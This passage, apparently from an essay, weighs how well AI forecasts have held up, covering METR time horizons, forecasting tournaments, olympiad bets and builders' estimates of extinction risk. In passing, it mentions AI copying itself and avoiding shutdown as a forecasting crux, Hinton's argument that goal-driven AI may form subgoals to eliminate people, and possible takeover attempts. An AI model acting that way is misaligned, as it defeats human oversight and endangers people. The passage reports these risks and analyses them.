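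Whether the gap closes depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment METR made inside Anthropic in October. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments with AI, but it expected overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures because research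 has other bottlenecks.

Faster research shortens the doubling time and slower growth in chips lengthens it, and past horizons can't show which effect will be larger. For a near milestone, the choice of doubling time makes a modest difference. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach it in about September 2027 if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and in about June 2028 if they go back to doubling every seven months. The gap between METR's tasks and real work matters more. If models need a horizon ten times longer to do a month of ordinary research work, that adds 3.3 doublings and moves the dates to about September 2028 and May 2030.

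## Which method has been more accurate

Most of the forecasts described so far are well known because they turned out strikingly right or wrong, so they are a poor sample for comparing methods. Tournaments and surveys give better evidence because many people answer the same questions in advance and researchers later score every answer. But none of the organisers told some forecasters to extend curves and others to reason from how intelligence works, so the closest available comparison is between people, who may use either method, and a mechanical rule that extends the current trend.

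### People against a mechanical rule

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The tournament had four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Most of the superforecasters had earned the title by predicting geopolitical events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters' accuracy lasted for several years, but that research was also about geopolitics.

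By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. These covered subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts on these questions with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

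The participants did have some skill, since they were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored at about the participants' third percentile. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The rules benefited from the choice of questions, because many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. For example, predicting that nobody will use a nuclear weapon in the next two years takes no insight and is usually right.

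On AI, both groups thought the actual outcome was unlikely. The table gives the probability each group assigned to it. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
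| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The overall comparison with the trend rule combines these questions with others that were easy to predict from past data, so the rule could have won overall and still failed on AI. A rough check suggests the rule would have done well on two of the four. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and the best model scored 67.5% in June 2022. Another gain of the same size would have given about 91% in 2024, the year in which several models passed 86%. On MATH, the best score rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, and a straight line through those points reaches 100% around the end of 2023. The line overestimated progress, while the forecasters underestimated it. This check is weak evidence because each trend rests on only two points, and it is easy to pick a convenient pair afterwards.

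A rule like this was of little use for the olympiad question, because in 2022 AI systems had no series of olympiad results to extend. Assuming no change would have given a gold medal almost no chance. To give a sensible probability, forecasters had to reason about which abilities gold required and how soon models might acquire them. The experts did this better than the superforecasters, but neither group did it well.

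Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. The forecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology, since they expected slow progress in climate technology to speed up and fast progress in AI, at least on these benchmarks, to slow down.

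Some forecasters learn from this kind of error. Steinhardt's benchmark contest, in which forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH in the first year, continued until 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year (their stated probabilities matched the results more closely), but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

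Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from the public, analysed all of its own AI questions and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive ones. It was answering a critic who had called its record on yes-or-no questions "near chance". The dispute concerns the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus objected to equating a score of 0.207 with flipping a coin, but always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the events happen, always saying 30% scores 0.21 without any knowledge of the individual questions. Metaculus did better on questions that asked for a number, for which a trend is often available.

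### A year of forecasts about 2025

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 who took part. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and they were mostly junior. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group was much more inclined than the tournament's participants to expect fast progress.

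| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

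The forecasters were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little too high on software repairs and too low on the other two benchmarks. Some also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about 81% of those ranges did across the five benchmarks.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and Epoch AI thought one cause was that participants failed to extend the existing trend. In explaining their reasoning, some wrote that the benchmark looked hard and settled on a low figure. Others made the forecast worse by expecting, plausibly, that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks.

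The contrast is even clearer on FrontierMath, where Epoch AI's analyst had used a theory of the benchmark. About a quarter of its problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. If models could soon do most graduate problems, a score near 75% by the end of the year seemed reasonable. The result was 40.7%, almost exactly the median forecast. He blamed his reliance on the levels, which do not very cleanly separate what models can and cannot do, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer without a full argument. He also said he had read too much into OpenAI's o3, which had raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the benchmark's release.

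Across the benchmarks and revenue, the forecasters did worst on revenue, where only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Extrapolation was part of the problem, because many of them assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year. It actually grew about 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

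Participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued, probably correctly, that models could not invent a truly new threat. But OpenAI's definition of a high rating also covered models that give meaningful help to someone with basic training, and models met that condition. A requirement argument fails like this when the forecaster rules out one route to a result and overlooks another.

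Views about the distant future made no clear difference to accuracy. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters.

### Forecasts for 2026

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reviewed a longer list of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had done better, and leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. He suggests reading a company leader's forecast of "six months" as six to 18 months.

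Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had expected a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but it was already 53% at the end of 2025. An article he published in March 2025 also included projections that assumed existing trends would continue, and about half of them were too low.

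Todd's explanation concerns extrapolation itself. In early 2025, forecasters could extend an older, slower trend or a faster one that had begun in 2024, and nobody knew which would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between them, and progress followed the faster one. He had also treated benchmark gains as additive when they were closer to multiplicative. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster thinking in percentage points expects a comparable step from 10% to reach 12%, while one thinking in ratios expects it to reach 20%. Two people who both extend the trend can therefore differ by years because one starts the line in 2019 and the other in 2024, or because they use different scales.

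Many experts seem to have used the slower trend for METR's time horizons, a doubling every seven months, or one very like it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panel members forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. At a seven-month doubling time, 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's model Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

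Their longer forecast was slower than the old trend. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which at seven months each leads to about September 2027. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. They may have expected progress to slow down, or thought METR would run out of suitable tasks, but the data available in April 2026 showed little sign of a slowdown. Over the previous nine months, panel members who answered both times had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040, by 0.2 points among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

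Mathematics produced the largest error. Todd reports that the median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In 2025, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd reports an apparent AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions that have known answers and having a new idea. This mechanistic argument led him to discount a rising trend that he already knew about.

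Forecasters also seem to follow the current mood. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, the people it tracks moved their dates for general AI earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Todd was the only one to move his date earlier in 2025. Yet METR's time horizons, the best-known trend, grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. Most of these people may have had good reasons to move their dates later that year, such as disappointing products, but they were not following METR's trend.

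### The olympiad predictions as a test

After arguing in 2021 about whether AI progress is smooth, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded predictions on whether an AI could win gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

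A *likelihood ratio* measures how far such a result should shift trust from one forecaster to the other. It is the probability one of them gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16 / 0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour. If none did, it would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Both men thought gold unlikely, so the lack of one would have been only weak evidence. Somebody who trusted them equally beforehand would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, moving from 50% to 67%.

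In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Christiano had said beforehand that it would be reasonable not to update very much on the outcome, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. He had also said that a gold in only some of the four years from 2022 to 2025, without the hardest problem, should count for somewhat less. The models did not solve the hardest problem, and no AI had won gold in the three earlier contests.

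Readers had warned that a medal was a noisy measure. One, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, argued that programs could already solve most of the geometry by algebra once someone had put the problem into equations, so a machine could earn a large share of the points without any of the ability needed for the hardest problem. On this view, gold was much more likely relative to solving the hardest problem than Christiano estimated, and the 2025 result fits this view well.

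Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the models' medal at the 2025 olympiad required abilities that AI had mostly shown before. On the difficulty scale used by the American team's coach, the five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they didn't solve was rated 50. A specialised Google system had already solved an olympiad problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 a Google language model had solved one rated 30 from the American national competition. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had contained so many easy problems. Epoch AI was nevertheless impressed that the models wrote five complete proofs with a single attempt at each.

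This argument is about what the medal added to what people knew in June 2025. The two predictions date from more than three years earlier, when none of those abilities existed, so Yudkowsky keeps his advantage even though the problems were easy. But that advantage is partly luck, because with harder problems that year the models might have won only silver, and Christiano would have had the better forecast. A 2 to 1 ratio is modest evidence even without a discount. It supports Yudkowsky's general expectation of abrupt advances only to the extent that this expectation led to his 16% forecast.

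### Dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI have a longer and worse record. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed them in 2012, and Armstrong and colleagues summarise the results. Excluding those after 2100, the predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made.

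If people had been gathering information about a real date, later predictions should have been closer to that date and to each other. The predictions in the database showed no sign of converging, and those whose deadline had passed looked much like those whose deadline had not. The analysis also found no difference between experts and non-experts, but AI Impacts later attributed that finding to a spreadsheet error. The database is also of limited use here because the researchers did not compare the accuracy of different methods.

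The paper links these poor results to research showing that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, learn quickly whether they were right and can break the problem into parts. Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive gets no repetition, and no feedback for decades. The paper recommends asking experts to design a simple model and letting the model make the prediction, since this is often more accurate than the same experts' direct judgment. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores meets the conditions for good judgment much better, because the forecaster soon sees the answer and can try again.

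Volunteers checked the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil did surprisingly well, but his assessment of his own record was very inaccurate. Forecasters' accounts of their own success, even frank ones, are therefore weak evidence until someone else checks them.

### What other technologies add

AI's history is too short to settle the comparison, so it helps to look at fields with longer ones. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts. Others came from formulas in which cost falls steadily with time, as in Moore's law, or by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, as in Wright's law. For a fair comparison,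 the formulas used only the data available at each starting date.

The formulas were more accurate overall, but both they and the experts underestimated progress in almost every technology. The researchers attributed this to policies and market changes that transformed the energy sector. In 2026, the seven-month trend in time horizons was also more accurate than many people's guesses but still underestimated progress.

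Shannon Fye, Steven Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasting methods across many kinds of technology in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Of all the sources, however, experts had the most predictions that eventually came true, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

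This matches the record of AI builders quite well. Hinton was right for decades that neural networks would work but had no good way to predict when, while Legg got his date from a graph of computing power. The match is limited, though, because experts can raise the share of their predictions that eventually come true by predicting things that are bound to happen, and quantitative forecasters mostly choose subjects that already have data.

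Extrapolation helps least on subjects without data. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would write notes to themselves while working, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10^25 FLOP. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that China would bring its AI laboratories together under central control by mid-2026, but they were still competing that December.

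Nardo credits "taking log-linear graphs seriously" for the successful predictions about capability, and conceptual reasoning for predictions about how AI systems might misbehave. No such graph exists for how voters will react to job losses. The lack of graphs mainly affects forecasts of AI's consequences, where Hinton and Amodei also did worst. However, Nardo's evidence is the record of one forecaster, Kokotajlo, who attracts this attention partly because so much of his 2021 scenario came true.

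### Selection

The forecasters people study are often those who correctly predicted something surprising. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that this is a bad way to find good judgment. Using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from a survey of professional economists, they showed that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event may well be a worse forecaster than average.

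Judging forecasters only by their successful calls can favor the worse forecaster. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten possible breakthroughs happens. A careful forecaster announces a breakthrough 20% of the time when it is coming and 1% of the time when it isn't. A bold forecaster announces one half the time, whatever the evidence. The bold forecaster is wrong on 50% of questions and the careful one on about 9%, but when a breakthrough does happen, the bold forecaster is two and a half times as likely to have announced it. Counting false alarms as well corrects this, because the bold forecaster has about 45 in every hundred questions and the careful one about one.

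Both methods should be judged on their failed forecasts as well as their successes. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but how much depends on his other forecasts. The same is true of Legg, for his date, and of the builders who bet on scale. Some trends also turn out to be false alarms, such as the 3.4-month doubling time for training compute that Amodei and Hernandez found in 2018.

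Lists of predictions can mislead in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Events had settled five of them by September 2026, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad had come true. The misses included Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of this list would conclude that people exaggerate AI progress, while a reader of Todd's would conclude that they underestimate it. Both lists are accurate about the forecasts they cover. Bold predictions by famous people attract attention when they are too early, while a panel's median answer is cautious and fast progress easily overtakes it.

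Benchmarks also have a selection effect. Researchers publish a new test when current models do badly on it, and developers then work to improve their scores. Untested abilities may improve more slowly, so forecasters' repeated underestimates of benchmark scores may exaggerate how much they underestimate AI progress in general. This effect can't fully explain the underestimates, because forecasts of revenue were also far too low.

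### How many forecasts a fair comparison needs

Even an unbiased collection of forecasts would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a fraction p₁ of forecasts by one method come true and a fraction p₂ by the other. The number of forecasts needed from each method is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

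If one method is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.40 / 0.16, or about 20 forecasts per method. If they are right 60% and 50% of the time, it gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. The number rises steeply because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates. The Ledger's one success in five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 72% for the true success rate.

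The forecasts also have to be independent, and forecasts about AI seldom are. A single model can set the record on several benchmarks in the same week, so someone who underestimated that model will be wrong about all of them. If the errors on n questions have a pairwise correlation of r, the questions are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey count as 1.7 questions, and a thousand benchmarks would count as about two. The 421 participants do not help much, because they were all forecasting the same events.

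On the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios multiply to about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If all four happened because language models improved faster than expected, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of about 2.8 to 1. The right figure is probably between these two, and nearer the lower one.

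There are at most a couple of dozen forecasts among the best-documented ones by AI builders, from Simon and Moravec to Legg and Amodei. Many mix the two methods, and nearly all the recent ones depend on whether neural networks would keep improving. A very large difference in accuracy might show up in so few forecasts, but a moderate one would not. The claim that trend extrapolation beats expert judgment therefore rests mainly on the tournament's pooled questions and on studies of other technologies.

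Scoring forecasts by how close they came would give more information about each one than counting hits and misses. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as "false, but close" a forecast that models as good as o3 would run on a modest amount of memory by the third quarter of 2025. One quarter later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that scored about as well as o3. In a count of hits and misses, that error is equal to Simon's thirty-year miss on chess.

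Sarma and colleagues propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. To compare methods, the organisers would also have to ask each forecaster how they reached their answer. If such tournaments produced ten independent questions a year for each method, researchers could distinguish an 80% success rate from a 40% one within two years, but would need nearly four decades to distinguish 60% from 50%.

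## Weighing builders' judgments of risk

Some builders put a probability on AI killing everyone. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), these numbers spread from specialist forums to lawmakers, investors and the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of this within ten years above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team; *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

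Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, objected to such figures in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He pointed out that people hear an expert estimate when someone with Hubinger's title says 10%, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. He is right about the overall number, but a risk estimate combines several judgments, and people do have track records on some of them.

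### The parts of a risk estimate

One way to split the estimate is into three factors:

risk by a given date = P(capable AI by then) × P(it acts dangerously, if it exists) × P(people fail to prevent disaster, if it does)

Suppose a worried forecaster gives these factors 80%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 20%, and a relaxed forecaster gives them 50%, 10% and 20%, which multiply to 1%. Later examples use the same two forecasters.

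Only the first factor, timing, has trends to extrapolate, such as those in compute and time horizons. Forecasters get regular feedback on these trends, but someone still has to judge what level would be dangerous.

Curves for how AI systems behave are newer and harder to use. The graphs in the blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) are "fake" because they show one researcher's impressions. In his view, more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. These measures cover behaviour that people can check. Experts disagree about whether the trend will continue once systems do things that people can't check, and anyone who extends the line assumes that it will.

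Trend extrapolation can't show whether people could prevent a disaster, because nobody has a series of serious AI takeover attempts to plot. The nearest track record is builders' forecasts of AI's effects on society, such as Hinton's about radiologists and Amodei's about code, and these have been less accurate than their other forecasts.

### Accuracy and views on risk

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament hoped to use short-run accuracy to help judge whose long-run views to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none were statistically significant.

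This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so skill at forecasting AI might still correlate with a particular view of AI risk. But a good general forecasting record did not help in choosing between the worried and the relaxed participants. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

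In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The organisers chose both groups for their views, so the results describe a disagreement between them, not expert opinion in general. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the economy tiny for at least a million years.

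Participants read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates barely converged. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk since GPT-4.

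Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. In the report's example, a participant whose estimate for 2100 is 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two figures average 25%, as they must, since otherwise she should already have changed her estimate. The further apart they are, the more she can learn from the question.

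One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. Dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures gives a rough chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. Almost all of the 170-fold difference therefore comes from what the groups expect to happen after AI reaches that level. Near-term progress in many AI capabilities, where trend data are best, was not a strong crux.

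The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. No measured curve extends far enough to show which starting point is better.

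### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about judging risk estimates by the forecaster's track record concerns Yudkowsky, who once planned to build a general AI but is not a builder. By 2022 he was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give this view no more weight than the view of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

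Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, based his case on a series of dramatic predictions:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he expected a small group with modest computers to have a few deep insights and build an AI that quickly improved itself and took over.
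- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the strength of arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.

The first two are clearly wrong. Garfinkel considered the others overconfident, but accepted that people could dispute this. He thought the nanotechnology case was especially relevant because it closely resembles the current prediction. He put existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

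He acknowledged that he had picked bad examples and that a full list would look better. Selection usually favors hits over false alarms, but he listed only the false alarms, so his examples don't give a success rate either.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, objected that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone's. Garfinkel replied that original thinkers do not necessarily have reliable probabilities. The first person to take an unpopular theory seriously may have done so because they were too confident, and is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

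Ngo also argued that the exact probability seldom matters. In a field this uncertain, few funding decisions would change if Yudkowsky were 90% sure of a claim when he should be 45% sure. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave a counterexample. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity helps only if AI doesn't end it first. Someone 99.99% sure of doom from AI, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, should expect that work to help in one case in 10,000. Someone 50% sure should expect it to help in one case in two, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable.

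Ngo answered that people should treat each expert's outlook as a whole, work out what it recommends, and divide their resources among the outlooks, rather than adopt experts' probabilities one question at a time. Shah accepted this as reasonable, but pointed out that the shares would still matter, since cutting one outlook's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources.

Ngo also described a hypothetical Kurzweil who foresaw the importance of compute because he believed that the future is predetermined and nobody can change it. This Kurzweil's advice on what to do would be worthless, even though his forecast was excellent. Similarly, Legg's early date for AGI is little evidence that he knows how to make AGI safe.

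Garfinkel later wrote that he had not properly defended his main claim, and that he should have either argued for it at more length or offered the post only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

One way to avoid cherry-picking examples is to score everything two people said in the same place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) does this for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson's debate, which ran to more than 700 pages between 2008 and 2013. "FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a single AI rising far above human intelligence within weeks or hours. For each claim, the reviewer asked whether later events would have surprised Yudkowsky's readers or Hanson's readers more.

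| Yudkowsky's side of the dispute | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Typing facts into a database by hand (the Cyc project) will not lead to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will arrive before computer simulations of scanned brains | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| AIs will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson |
| An improvement to one AI project will seldom help others | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson |

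Yudkowsky's most serious error was the last of these, his guess that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. He also expected that AIs would be unable to read one another's knowledge, but developers routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another, and most now build on the same basic design. The reviewer judged Hanson slightly more accurate than Yudkowsky, or equally accurate if Cyc is given a lot of weight.

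Other points were too vague to score. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted that simple designs would generalise widely, but the reviewer searched and found no clear statement of this. One reader commented that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been no better than astrology. Another reader thought the reviewer had misread the evidence in several places.

All five claims are about how AI would develop, not what an AI would want or whether people could control it. In 2023 Hanson put the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. A narrow win on Cyc and compute cannot settle that disagreement, but it is indirectly relevant because Yudkowsky's early case relied on a sudden jump that left no time to correct mistakes.

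Even the question of speed remains partly open. METR's October 2026 assessment found that AI seems to be accelerating research at Anthropic, which resembles the feedback loop Yudkowsky expected. But it is happening at a company with billions of dollars' worth of compute, while he imagined a small team in a basement.

### Where builders stand

Hinton bases his timeline on the pace of progress and his worry on an argument about goals. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report on his September BBC interview, reports that he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the chance of extinction, though he said nobody knows how to make a proper estimate and thought 1% would be silly. He had shortened his timeline again since 2023 and now thought the danger might come within ten years. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) describes his argument that an AI given a goal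 may work out subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody intended harm.

In October Hinton put the risk to humanity at 10% to 20% over the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the figure unscientific and wrong, according to Shaw's *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity* (2026). Huang had also said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). That is false, since Hinton was right about neural networks for decades. He was wrong about radiologists because he overlooked how hospitals work, which is a reason to doubt his view of how institutions will cope but not his view of how an AI might form subgoals. Huang also has a financial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would affect.

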